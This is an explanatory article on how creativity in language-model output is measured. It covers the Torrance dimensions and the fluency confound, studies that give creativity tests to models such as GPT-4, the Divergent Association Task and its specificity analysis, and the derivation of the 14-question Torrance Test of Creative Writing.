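# Measuring creativity in machine-generated text: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration

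## What does creativity mean, and how did Torrance score it?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Language models can write short stories on request, and since 2023 researchers have tried to measure how creative those stories are. Many borrowed their measures from psychology. The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which the American psychologist E. Paul Torrance first published in 1966, score a person's answers to open-ended tasks for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Researchers first gave these tests to language models, and later rewrote the four dimensions as yes-or-no questions about a finished story. The Torrance Test of Creative Writing has 14 such questions.

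Fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration changed meaning between Torrance's tests and the tests used on stories. Torrance measured fluency by counting ideas, while the story tests use the word to cover such things as pacing and endings. Knowing what psychologists mean by creativity, and what the scores meant for people, helps in interpreting a score for a machine-written story.

### Definitions

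The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that people call three things creative: a person, a process (the way someone works) and a product (which may be an idea, an object or a performance). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds the environment that helps or hinders creative work. The distinction matters for measurement because a test of a person's abilities and a judgement of a finished poem are evidence about different things.

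Most definitions of creativity focus on what is produced. The usual one requires both originality and effectiveness. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger named it in their 2012 article, "The Standard Definition of Creativity". Other psychologists replace "effective" with "useful", "fit" or "appropriate to the task". The definition includes effectiveness because originality isn't enough. A random string of letters, for example, may be new without being creative. Kant recognized this problem in 1790, when he remarked that there can be "original nonsense".

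Neither originality nor usefulness can make up for a lack of the other. *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco, 2026) illustrates this with an aeroplane built from cinder blocks, which might score 1 out of 1 for originality and 0 for usefulness. Adding the scores ties it with an invention that scores 0.5 on each, which seems wrong. Multiplying them correctly gives the aeroplane 0, but gives the other invention only 0.25. Kim and Runco therefore take the square root of the product, which keeps the aeroplane at 0 and gives the other invention 0.5. They also allow unequal weights, so that usefulness can count for more in judging vaccines than in judging paintings.

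Their formula allows further factors, such as intention. They argue that if intention is included, anything an AI system makes alone scores zero on it, and so zero overall. This result follows from the choice of definition. That definition would give a dull machine-written story and a startling one the same mark, so it cannot help compare them.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gives three conditions for creativity, one more than the standard definition. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) writes that creative people can produce thoughts or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them, which she calls psychological creativity, from historical creativity, which requires that, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had the idea before. Her example of psychological creativity is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read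 *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The thought is new to her, although Shakespeare had it first.

Boden also distinguishes three kinds of surprise. An idea can be surprising because it is improbable, like an outsider winning a horse race, and unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas are often surprising for this reason. It can also be surprising because it fits a familiar style in a way nobody had noticed. Or it can seem impossible until someone changes the rules of the style, as Schoenberg did, on Boden's account, when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, turned the three conditions for creativity into a formula by multiplying novelty, usefulness and surprise.

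Not everyone accepts that value belongs in the definition. The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird argue that an elaborate torture device could be creative even if it failed to torture anyone because it killed its victims at once. Berys Gaut adds a condition about origins, arguing that a beautiful and unique snowflake is not creative because no agent made it. A reader who agrees with Gaut may doubt that a language model's story can be creative in the full sense. Boden sets that dispute aside and asks whether a computer's output could at least *appear* creative, and studies of finished texts can do the same.

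### From Guilford to the Torrance tests

Researchers usually trace the modern study of creativity to 1950, when J. P. Guilford called for it in his presidential address to the American Psychological Association. Guilford went on to make divergent thinking, which means producing many different answers to an open question, central to the field. Intelligence tests mostly call for convergent thinking, which means finding the one correct answer.

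The best-known divergent-thinking exercise is the Alternate Uses Task, in which people list unusual uses for a common object such as a brick. Macmillan's *Instructions for Guilford's Alternate Uses Task* credit it to Guilford and three colleagues, give a copyright date of 1960, and describe it as a revision of an earlier "unusual uses" test.

Two of Torrance's first pupils in Georgia were so inventive that they "drove me to distraction", he recalls in *Test Developer Profiles*, and in 1943 he wrote his first creativity test. At the University of Minnesota, he reviewed more than fifty definitions then in use and settled on one that describes creative thinking as a process of sensing problems or gaps in information, making guesses about them, testing and perhaps revising the guesses, and communicating the result.

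Oddly, the definition mentions neither novelty nor value, and it could also describe good detective work. Torrance's test scores are based much more on the work of Guilford, who had already identified the ability to generate many, diverse and original ideas, than on this definition.

The tests come in a verbal form, which people answer in writing, and a figural form, which they answer by drawing. *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests* (Alabbasi, Paek and colleagues, 2022) describes the six activities of the verbal form. Three start from a picture. The test-taker writes questions about it, then guesses at causes, then at consequences, with five minutes for each. The other three last ten minutes each and ask for improvements to a product, unusual uses of an object (cardboard boxes in one version, tin cans in the other), and the results of an impossible situation. As an example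 of the last kind, *The games people played*, in Sales & Marketing Management, asks what would happen if clouds had strings that hung down to Earth. For the unusual-uses activity, Torrance had also tried Guilford's brick, but switched to tin cans and books because children handle those more often.

Torrance's original scheme gives answers four scores. Fluency is the number of relevant ideas. Flexibility is the number of categories those ideas fall into. Originality is the rarity of the ideas, which a scorer judges by how often other people gave the same answer. Elaboration is the amount of detail.

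The scheme barely measures effectiveness, which is half of the standard definition of creativity. An answer must be "relevant", meaning that it counts as a use for the object, but a brilliant use scores no higher than a feeble one. The scheme also counts an answer as novel if it is uncommon among the people in the comparison group, which matches neither of Boden's senses, since the answer need not be new to the person who gives it or new to history.

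### Two lists of uses for a brick

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people, including Maya and Tom, each list uses for a brick. A use earns one point for originality if fewer than 5 of the 100 people thought of it. Each detail beyond the bare use earns one point for elaboration. The figures in brackets show how many of the 100 people gave each use.

| Category | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
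| Building | wall (80) | wall (80), path (40), barbecue (22) |
| Weight | doorstop (55) | doorstop (55), paperweight (48), bookend (15), holding down a tarpaulin (12), sinking a fishing net (3) |
| Tool | none | breaking a window (30), knocking in a tent peg (9), sharpening a knife (4) |
| Play | none | goalpost (4) |
| Pigment | paint (2) | none |
| Heat | bed warmer (3) | none |

Maya has four ideas in four categories, so she scores 4 for fluency and 4 for flexibility. Two of her ideas, the paint and the bed warmer, are rare, so she scores 2 for originality. For the paint, she would grind up the brick and mix the powder with oil. For the bed warmer, she would warm the brick by the fire and wrap it in a towel. These four details give her 4 for elaboration.

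Tom has twelve ideas, also in four categories. Three of the ideas are rare: the fishing net, the knife and the goalpost. He adds detail only to the goalpost, which is "for a game in the street", and this earns him one point for elaboration.

| Score | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 4 | 12 |
| Flexibility | 4 | 4 |
| Originality | 2 | 3 |
| Elaboration | 4 | 1 |
| Share of ideas that are rare | 50% | 25% |

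Tom beats Maya on originality, though only a quarter of his ideas are rare against half of hers. The reason is plain once the score is written as a product:

originality total = number of ideas × share of ideas that are rare

Maya's originality total is 4 × 0.5 = 2, and Tom's is 12 × 0.25 = 3. Anyone who keeps adding ideas that average 0.25 points will eventually pass Maya's total. When people differ much more in how many ideas they write than in how unusual those ideas are, the originality total depends mostly on the length of the list.

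The comparison group matters just as much. Suppose Maya and Tom were the only two people in the sample, and a use counted as original whenever the other person had missed it. Both listed the wall and the doorstop, so neither would get credit for those. Maya would keep her 2 points, but Tom's score would rise to 10 for the same answers, with credit for the paperweight and the bookend.

### The fluency confound

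Psychologists call this the fluency confound and usually describe it with correlations. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Near 1, people who score high on one measure also score high on the other. Near 0, knowing one score doesn't help you guess the other. Below 0, one score tends to fall as the other rises.

In a 1979 article, Dennis Hocevar called ideational fluency "a confounding factor in the measurement of originality". He statistically removed the part of students' originality scores that fluency could account for, and found the remainder too unreliable to be of much use. Flexibility scores have the same problem, because a person can't use more categories than they have ideas.

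The link between fluency and originality should not be treated entirely as an artefact, though, because obvious uses tend to come to mind first. Paul Christensen, Guilford and Robert Wilson reported in 1957 that people's later answers in a session were less common than their early ones. Someone who keeps going may therefore reach better ideas as well as more of them, so removing all the influence of fluency could also remove some real creativity.

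Each proposed remedy has a drawback. Dividing originality by fluency gives the percentages in the table and puts Maya ahead, but a person who wrote down only the paint idea would score 100%. Asking everyone for the same number of ideas removes the difference in length, but also any information about who could have gone on. In 2008, Paul Silvia and colleagues proposed that each person pick their own two best ideas and that judges rate those two for creativity. Under this rule Tom gains nothing from his paperweight, and the score no longer depends on how many other people took the test, but it does depend on the judges and on whether people can tell which of their ideas are good.

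The last of these three seems the most sensible for comparing people, because it keeps the advantage of a long search without awarding points for each item. A count of rare answers, reported without the lengths of the lists, is weak evidence that one person is more original than another.

### How the scoring changed

In the 1984 edition of his tests, Torrance dropped flexibility from the figural form because it correlated very highly with fluency, as Alabbasi and colleagues explain. He replaced it with a score for the abstractness of the titles that people give their drawings and another for "resistance to premature closure", the ability to leave an incomplete figure open instead of finishing it in the quickest way. He also added a checklist of 13 creative strengths to the figural form, including humour, fantasy and storytelling.

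The verbal form, by contrast, kept flexibility and now reports scores for fluency, flexibility and originality, but not elaboration. The publisher, Scholastic Testing Service (STS), lists these three scores, as does the Ohio Department of Education's *Torrance Test of Creative Thinking*, an entry in the state's list of approved assessments for 2024–25.

Neither form of the Torrance test reports all four dimensions today, so researchers who speak of "the four Torrance dimensions" mean the original scheme. Elaboration, which in the story tests covers depth of setting, character and subtext, is now scored only on the form that people answer with drawings.

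The two forms hardly seem to measure the same thing, either. Torrance reported a correlation of only 0.06 between them. A later study of Turkish seventh-graders, which Alabbasi and colleagues cite, found 0.18 for originality and 0.33 for fluency. If a child's originality in words poorly predicts their originality in drawings, there is little reason to assume that originality in listing uses for a brick predicts originality in fiction.

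Torrance warned against adding the scores into one total because he thought each had its own meaning. Users have widely ignored this warning, and the publisher's materials for the figural form include an overall "creativity index". Scores based on rarity also go out of date, since an answer that was rare in the 1960s may be common now. Kimball (1987), in *An Analysis of the Validity of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking*, assumed that society had changed a good deal since the 1960s, so she gave the tests to interior design students and compared the original scoring guide for originality with a new one.

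ASCD's *Why You Shouldn't Trust Creativity Tests* argues that using creativity test scores to choose children for gifted programmes is unfair and wastes resources. How well the scores predict later achievement is also disputed.

### Judging the work itself

The main alternative is consensual assessment, which doesn't involve counting. The social psychologist Teresa Amabile set it out in a 1982 article and in her 1983 book *The Social Psychology of Creativity*. People make something, such as a collage or a short poem, and experts in the field rate how creative each piece is. For example, professional painters rate paintings, and published authors rate stories.

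The judges must work independently, and the researcher gives them no training or definition of creativity. They rate the pieces against one another instead of against an absolute standard. If their ratings are similar, the researcher uses them as the measure of creativity.

Amabile's method gives up on defining creativity to some extent. Psychologists often do without a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a sample of journal articles on creativity in which only 38% defined the term explicitly. Amabile did define a creative product as one that is both novel and appropriate to a task with no set route to a solution, but her judges never see this definition.

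Consensual assessment is nonetheless known as the "gold standard" of the field. According to *Trouble with Creativity*, its appeal is that it is based on actual creative work and judges that work much as the wider world does. Unlike the Torrance scores, it lets judges weigh value along with novelty. But it needs experts, who are expensive, and its ratings hold only within the set of pieces the judges saw. A story ranked first among twenty weak ones might rank last among twenty good ones. Because the method depends on the judges' consensus, researchers also have to show that the judges agree.

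Correlation is not enough to measure agreement between judges, because their scores correlate perfectly even if one always gives two points fewer than the other. For yes-or-no answers, researchers often use kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa corrects for the fact that two readers who say yes to nearly everything will agree most of the time, whatever they think of the stories.

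Suppose two readers each answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 stories, and each says yes to 80 of them. If they answered at random in those proportions, they would on average both say yes to 64 stories and both say no to 4, and so agree on 68. If they actually agree on 84, that is 16 more than chance out of a possible 32, so kappa is 16 ÷ 32, or 0.5.

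## What do Torrance-style tests show when a language model takes them?

In 2022 Claire Stevenson and colleagues gave the Alternate Uses Task to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and found its answers less original than people's. A year later its successor, GPT-4, took the Torrance tests and scored in the top 1% for originality. Much of the work since then has been about whether such a score means the same thing for a model as for a student.

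### GPT-4 takes the Torrance tests

Guzik, Byrge and Gilde (2023), in *The originality of machines*, gave GPT-4 all six activities of the verbal form. They typed the instructions into ChatGPT word for word, left the settings unchanged, and made eight attempts with no memory carried over between them. They described the test's pictures in plain words because ChatGPT could not yet process images. Because ChatGPT writes faster than any person, they replaced the time limits with the test's cap on the number of answers, which is 25 for asking questions about a picture and 50 for unusual uses.

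For comparison, 24 undergraduates took the test by hand under the normal time limits. Research assistants copied GPT-4's answers by hand, and human scorers at STS, the test's publisher, marked all 32 sets without knowing which came from a machine. STS then ranked each set against 2,718 students of college age and above. The scorers did not rate elaboration, which the verbal form no longer reports.

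| Dimension | GPT-4, average percentile | Students, average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 99 | 61.2 |
| Flexibility | 97.1 | 56.8 |
| Originality | 99 | 59.3 |

The fluency confound may inflate the originality figure, since all eight of GPT-4's attempts reached the 99th percentile for fluency. The impossible-situation activity gives better evidence of originality. Scorers counted 95% of GPT-4's answers there as original, against 24% of the students', so GPT-4's individual ideas were rarer on this activity. In flexibility, GPT-4 had no statistically significant lead over the students on guessing causes, guessing consequences or improving a product.

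Guzik and colleagues chose the Torrance tests partly because the publisher keeps the questions private, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen them in training. This partly answers an objection that Ryan Burnell of the Alan Turing Institute raised about a different study, that a chatbot might simply be repeating uses from its training data. MIT Technology Review's *AI just beat a human test for creativity* (2023) describes that study, in which Koivisto and Grassini gave three chatbots and 256 people the Alternate Uses Task, asking for uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Six assessors, who did not know that machines had written some of the answers, rated the chatbots higher on average, although the best human answers beat the chatbots' best. GPT-4 could still have seen questions of the same type as Torrance's, since his unusual-uses activity is the Alternate Uses Task with a different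 object.

Later comparisons have mostly agreed with Koivisto and Grassini that models outscore the average person but not the top human scorers. CORDIS's *Is AI more creative than us?* reports the same pattern from a study by Karim Jerbi's group. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) tested 14 models in early 2025, and all of them outscored the average person on the Alternate Uses Task. However, only 3 of the 1,061 scored responses reached the top 10% of human performance.

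That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's score in the 99th percentile. The scoring may partly explain the difference, since Haase and colleagues used a program to rate originality instead of counting rare ideas. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) calls the human-machine comparisons as a whole contradictory and attributes this to differences in method.

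### Seven hundred questions

*Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares six models, including GPT-3.5, two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers thought the original test had too few questions to give reliable results, so they had GPT-4 write 100 for each of seven verbal tasks, and people checked them. Several tasks closely follow Torrance's activities, such as unusual uses and product improvement. Another is to write a short story from a title like "The Invisible Elephant". Each model answered all 700 questions, and GPT-4 scored every answer on all four dimensions, on a scale that went up to 5.

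The models did best on elaboration and worst on originality, with fluency and flexibility in between. This does not contradict Guzik and colleagues' result, because they compared GPT-4's originality with that of people, while Zhao and colleagues had no human test-takers. Zhao and colleagues' result means only that GPT-4 gave the models lower marks for originality than for elaboration. A model with an originality mark of 3.7 might still be more original than most students.

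Scores also depended on the prompt. Explaining to a model what a creative answer looks like raised its flexibility and originality. Assigning it a role, such as farmer or artist, raised originality, but every role except scientist also lowered fluency and flexibility.

Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4's marking against human judgement, but the check is weak. Twenty people picked the more creative answer in each of 84 pairs. The researchers turned these choices into scores by giving the preferred answer the higher of GPT-4's two marks for the pair, and the other answer the lower. The resulting "human" scores correlated with GPT-4's at 0.56. But they were GPT-4's own marks, sometimes swapped within a pair, so random choices would probably have produced a positive correlation too.

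### Why counting ideas fails

On the unusual-uses questions, all six models got almost full marks for fluency (4.86 to 5), so fluency scores can't be used to distinguish them. Their originality scores ranged from 3.67 to 4.67.

A harder test would fix that, but not the underlying problem. When a person works against the clock, the length of the list reflects how easily ideas come and how long the person keeps trying. The length of a model's list depends largely on how many ideas the prompt requests. Suppose a quarter of a model's ideas are rare, as a quarter of Tom's were in the brick example. The model earns about 3 points for originality if asked for 12 ideas, and 25 if asked for 100, as long as the share of rare ideas stays the same. Psychologists could argue about how much of the link between fluency and originality in people was real, but an experimenter can more or less choose a model's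 score by changing the number of ideas requested.

When Haase and colleagues asked models for 100 uses per object, many, especially the smaller ones, gave fewer. The shortfall probably reflects how well a model follows instructions more than how creative it is.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Discussion*, reported all four Torrance scores but treated fluency and flexibility as less informative, because models can easily produce many answers. They were testing a way to make models more creative, in which four copies of GPT-3.5 exchange ideas for five rounds, each in a role such as futurist or environmentalist. They compared it with a single copy alone and with a method in which copies debate each other's answers.

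A language model can give many more answers on these tests without becoming much more original. On questions like "Name all the round things you can think of", debate raised the average number of answers from 14 to 26, but originality rose only from 2.46 to 2.61 out of 5. Role-playing discussion produced fewer answers, 17, but scored 3.65 for originality. On the Alternate Uses Task, a method that brainstorms and then keeps only the best ideas reduced the number of answers from 9.0 to 4.6 and raised originality.

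Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu (2025) removed fluency from their test in *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity*. In an earlier pilot, people could give up to ten answers, and the researchers suspected that many hadn't tried to reach ten. In the new test, 24 students and 24 language models each gave exactly three answers per item. The items called for invented words and metaphors, such as a new name for angry small dogs ("fur missiles" was one answer).

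An automatic scoring tool gave the models an average of 0.52 and the students 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were clearly ahead on originality and flexibility, while the gap in elaboration was small enough to be chance. Everyone's list was the same length, so list length cannot explain the result. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the students, who were all writing in a second language. The 24 models included only 20 distinct ones, because four took the test a second time with their randomness settings at maximum.

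Researchers disagree about which other dimensions to keep. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, rejected elaboration along with fluency, because the length of a model's output is as easy to adjust as the number of its ideas. *TeamLLM* (2026), like Lu and colleagues, treats elaboration as one of the two more useful scores.

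| Study | Fluency | Flexibility | Originality | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzik and colleagues | scored | scored | scored | not scored |
| Zhao and colleagues | scored | scored | scored | scored |
| Lu and colleagues | less weight | less weight | scored | scored |
| Dinu and colleagues | dropped | scored | scored | scored |
| Tan and colleagues | dropped | scored | scored | dropped |

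Tan and colleagues seem to have the better case on elaboration. Dinu and colleagues' tool measured it by counting words, and Lu and colleagues found that their human raters tended to favour longer answers. When a model was asked for one way a donkey and a horse are alike, it wrote a long sentence about both animals accompanying humans into space, and ten raters gave it an average of 3.88 out of 5 for elaboration. Originality is the only dimension that every study kept at full weight, and it is the hardest to score.

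### The Divergent Association Task

The Divergent Association Task, which Jay Olson and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids the problem of counting by asking everyone for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program scores the answers, usually using only the first seven valid words.

The program relies on semantic distance. It represents each word as a long list of numbers, which another program has worked out from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Words that turn up in similar contexts get similar lists. A quantity called cosine similarity compares two lists. It is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The distance between two words is 1 minus their similarity, and the score is the average distance over all pairs, times 100:

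score = 100 × (sum of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of words) ÷ (number of pairs)

In an invented example with only three words, someone writes *cat*, *dog* and *algebra*. The similarity is 0.8 for *cat* and *dog* and 0.1 for each of the other pairs, so the distances are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the score is about 67. If the person replaces *dog* with *thunder*, whose similarity is 0.15 to *cat* and 0.1 to *algebra*, the distances become 0.85, 0.9 and 0.9, and the score rises to about 88. Seven words make 21 pairs, so one careless choice lowers the score less.

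No part of the formula checks whether the words are any use, and Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, point out that the task mainly captures novelty. (Their own version adds a cue word to which every answer must relate.)

A simple program can also outscore both people and language models on this task. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) wrote a greedy algorithm that picks a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds whichever noun is on average least similar to those already chosen. It averaged 94.1 over 120 runs, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for 55 language models. The comparison is approximate because the human figure comes from a single set of word lists and the other two are averages of three sets, but the program's lead is too large for that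 to matter much.

A program could score well on this task just by choosing words that are far apart in meaning. That isn't creative in any ordinary sense, so a high score doesn't prove that the test-taker is creative. The score could still be informative if models that score well also do better creative work.

### Do the scores predict anything?

Schapiro and colleagues tested this by comparing the 55 models' scores on several creativity tests with their results on seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks measure creative writing. In Chatbot Arena, users choose between two models' responses to a writing prompt. In EQ-Bench, a language model compares responses to 32 prompts. In Lech Mazur's benchmark, several language models grade short stories that must include certain elements. The other four benchmarks cover output diversity, combining unrelated ideas, and generating ideas for scientific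 research.

Schapiro and colleagues calculated two numbers for each pairing of a test with a benchmark. The first, validity, is the correlation between the two. A high validity could be misleading because stronger models tend to do better at everything. For example, the creative-writing ranking from Chatbot Arena correlates at 0.87 with MMLU-Pro, an exam of general knowledge and reasoning, so any test that strong models do well on would seem to predict good writing.

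Specificity allows for this. The researchers predict each model's benchmark result from its MMLU-Pro score, subtract the prediction, and correlate the creativity test with what remains. Hocevar did much the same with fluency and originality in 1979. With a single measure of capability, the calculation comes down to three correlations:

specificity = (v − a × R) ÷ √(1 − R²)

Here v is the correlation between the test and the benchmark, a is the correlation between the test and general capability, and R is the correlation between the benchmark and general capability. Suppose v is 0.6 and R is 0.8 for two tests. If a is 0.6 for the first test, its specificity is (0.6 − 0.48) ÷ 0.6, or 0.2. If a is only 0.2 for the second, its specificity is (0.6 − 0.16) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.73. The tests predict the benchmark equally well, but the first adds little to what general capability already predicts.

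The formula also limits how high specificity can be. A test that predicted a benchmark perfectly would have v equal to 1 and a equal to R, so its specificity would be √(1 − R²). For Chatbot Arena that maximum is about 0.49, so a specificity of 0.39 there is about 80% of the maximum.

The table gives validity first and specificity second for three of the tests. One is the Remote Associates Test, an older test of convergent thinking. The test-taker sees three words, such as *cottage*, *swiss* and *cake*, and must find a word that goes with all of them (*cheese*). In the association-chain test, a model writes 20-word chains, with each word prompted by the one before, and a program measures how far the meaning shifts along each chain.

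| Test | Chatbot Arena | EQ-Bench | Mazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent Association Task | 0.49 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.68 |
| Association chains | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.76 / 0.52 |
| Remote Associates Test | 0.62 / 0.15 | 0.44 / 0.08 | 0.51 / 0.28 |

The Remote Associates Test seems to predict language models' writing quite well, but after controlling for general capability, the relationship is indistinguishable from zero on all three benchmarks. For these models, the test is therefore mostly another measure of general capability, which makes sense because each question has one right answer.

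The Divergent Association Task is the only test whose specificity is statistically significant on all three writing benchmarks. This is slightly surprising, since naming ten unrelated nouns has little in common with writing a story. The result is less solid than the table suggests because it depends partly on averaging scores from three sets of word lists. When Schapiro and colleagues used only GloVe, the set Olson's group used to score people, specificity fell to 0.29 on Chatbot Arena and 0.31 on EQ-Bench, and neither figure was significant. The Mazur result remained significant, but it is based on at most 21 models. EQ-Bench and Mazur both use model judges, so their results show how well the task predicts language models' judgments of fiction.

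None of the tests was a specific predictor of success at combining ideas or proposing research.

### Thirty-nine quasars

No test predicted how much a model's answers to one prompt differ from each other. This output diversity is separate from how unusual any single answer is. The Divergent Association Task had correlations of 0.30 and 0.06 with the two diversity benchmarks, and neither was statistically significant.

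GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 55 models on the task, but its answers were repetitive. When Schapiro and colleagues gave it the same prompt 40 times at the ordinary randomness setting, 39 of the answers included the word "quasar", and the 400 words it produced included only 98 different ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth, included "justice" in all 40 of its answers. Cohere's Command R+, which ranked fourteenth, used 351 different words, and its most frequent word, "galaxy", appeared only seven times.

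The formula doesn't detect this repetition because it only measures distances within one list. A model that submitted the same excellent list 40 times would get an excellent average. Torrance's originality score would detect the repetition if the comparison group were the model's own earlier answers, since "quasar" would then be one of the most common words in the sample. The issue rarely arises with people because they normally take the test once.

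Training seems to be part of the cause. Companies first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions, a step called instruction tuning. Schapiro and colleagues compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words over 40 answers from 296 to 97. The tuned version of Mistral 7B, a small model, used only 15 different words in its 40 answers and still outscored its base version. Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that tuning had made these models more creative.

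Schapiro and colleagues suggest that a high score could come from a memorised list of distant words, from something like the greedy algorithm inside the model, or from a broader ability to connect distant ideas. Only the broader ability should carry over to other creative work. Using "quasar" thirty-nine times looks more like a memorised list, though the repetition alone doesn't rule out the other two explanations.

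### The case for the tests

Divergent-thinking tests do not predict creative achievement well in people either. Schapiro and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that put the correlation between Alternate Uses scores and self-reported creative achievement at about 0.17 and 0.22, which means the scores account for 3% to 5% of the variation in reported achievement. Haase and colleagues cite a somewhat higher correlation of 0.27 between divergent thinking and creativity in general, and treat the tests as a measure of one part of creative potential. The human evidence for the Divergent Association Task is less direct, because it rests largely on correlations of 0.32 to 0.51 with the Alternate Uses Task.

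Next to these numbers, a correlation of 0.49 to 0.76 between the Divergent Association Task and models' creative writing looks very good. Some of the difference must come from the measures, since a benchmark score is much narrower than a person's lifetime achievements. The models also vary widely, from small open ones to GPT-5.4, and correlations tend to be higher when test-takers differ a lot. Even so, the specificity figures are mostly higher than the human correlations, so weak results in people are not a good reason to dismiss the task as meaningless for models.

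The tests are also cheap. Schapiro and colleagues spent about $150 to run four tests on 55 models, including the cost of developing the method, and did the scoring on a laptop. Guzik and colleagues, by contrast, needed assistants to copy out answers by hand and trained scorers to mark them. A researcher can also run a short test on a model dozens of times, which isn't possible with a person. Researchers would not have noticed the repetition of "quasar" from a single attempt.

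Models' scores depend more on the prompt than on the randomness setting. When Schapiro and colleagues varied the randomness setting, the models ranked in nearly the same order on the Divergent Association Task, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93. Haase and colleagues found that naming the task in the prompt moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the 49th percentile of human scores to the 78th. GPT-4o averaged 77.3 in their study and 84.5 in Schapiro and colleagues', a difference more than twice the gap between the average person and the average model.

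*CREATE* (2026) describes the Alternate Uses Task, the Divergent Association Task and the Remote Associates Test as comparatively easy for language models and reports that scores on them are saturating. Haase and colleagues saw no progress between 2023 and early 2025, but the best models that Schapiro and colleagues tested scored above 91 on the Divergent Association Task, compared with a human average of 78.4.

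These tests are best used as a quick screen, for instance to compare versions of one model on the same prompt, with the number of repeated answers reported next to the score. They are a poor basis for claiming that a model is more creative than people or that it writes good fiction.

Of the studies that gave models Torrance-style questions, only Zhao and colleagues' asked for a story. All six models scored higher for fluency, which counts ideas, than for originality on the unusual-uses questions, but the order reversed on the stories. GPT-3.5's fluency score fell from 5 on unusual uses to 4.16 on stories. A story may need only one idea, and adding more can make it worse.

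## How were the four dimensions turned into tests of a finished story?

Torrance's scoring needs a list of answers, but a short story is a single answer, and counting its ideas is a poor way to judge how good or new it is. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) kept Torrance's four dimensions but replaced the counting with 14 yes-or-no questions, a few under each dimension, for an expert to answer after reading the story. They called the set the Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW) and presented it in 2024 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

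Researchers still use the test. *NarrativeLoom* (2026) describes a storytelling system in which several AI personas collaborate. Two screenwriters, a producer and a journalist served as the expert judges and used the same 14 questions.

### Four design choices

Chakrabarty and colleagues settled four things before they had any questions.

The tests are still grouped under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Other researchers had already adapted these dimensions to science teaching, marketing and interface design, which suggested they might suit fiction too.

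The researchers judged the finished story instead of the process of writing it. Torrance's tests treat creativity as a process, but an observer never sees all of a writer's thinking, and it is hard to say where the process ends and the text begins. With a story written by a language model or published years ago, there is hardly any process to observe, which would be reason enough to judge the text. However, someone who reads only one story can't know whether the model would write nearly the same story next time, as GPT-5.4 did when it kept answering "quasar" on the Divergent Association Task.

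Chakrabarty and colleagues asked each reader for a yes or a no, plus a written reason of at least one to three sentences. They can count the answers and use the reasons to see what a reader had in mind. They defend the two-point scale by citing a 1971 paper in which Michael Matell and Jacob Jacoby found that the reliability and validity of questionnaire items did not depend on the number of points on the scale. They assume that this finding carries over to judging the ending of a story.

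Finally, Chakrabarty and colleagues scored each story by the number of questions it passed. No question depends on the answer to another, and no single failure makes a story uncreative. Torrance had warned against adding his scores together, and adding these gives the dimensions unequal weight. Fluency has five questions and each of the other dimensions has three, so fluency makes up 36% of the possible total and originality 21%. The researchers give no argument for this weighting, which follows from how many groups of suggestions they ended up with for each dimension.

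### From 126 suggestions to 14 questions

Chakrabarty and colleagues hired eight people to write the questions: two professors and a lecturer in creative writing, three master's students in fiction, a novelist for young adults and a screenwriter. They turned away authors who had only self-published, and paid each participant $70 for an hour.

After a video call about Torrance's dimensions, the participants had 20 minutes to write down up to five ways of measuring each dimension in fiction. They first worked without a story, then read a very short one from *The New Yorker* and used it to refine their lists. They produced 126 suggestions, about four per person for each dimension.

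Three of the researchers separately sorted all the suggestions into groups, then discussed and merged their groups. A novelist and a professor of creative writing joined the later meetings. This left 14 groups. From each group, the researchers took the most fully worded suggestion and, if it was not already a question, used GPT-4 to turn it into one.

The rewording could change the standard. One suggestion was that originality means the piece "isn't cliche". GPT-4 reworded this as "Is the story an original piece of writing without any cliches?" A reader who takes "any" literally would have to fail a good story for a single cliche.

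| Dimension | Tests |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Narrative Pacing; Scene vs Exposition; Language Proficiency and Literary Devices; Narrative Ending; Understandability and Coherence |
| Flexibility | Perspective and Voice Flexibility; Emotional Flexibility; Structural Flexibility |
| Originality | Originality in Theme and Content; Originality in Thought; Originality in Form and Structure |
| Elaboration | World Building and Setting; Character Development; Rhetorical Complexity |

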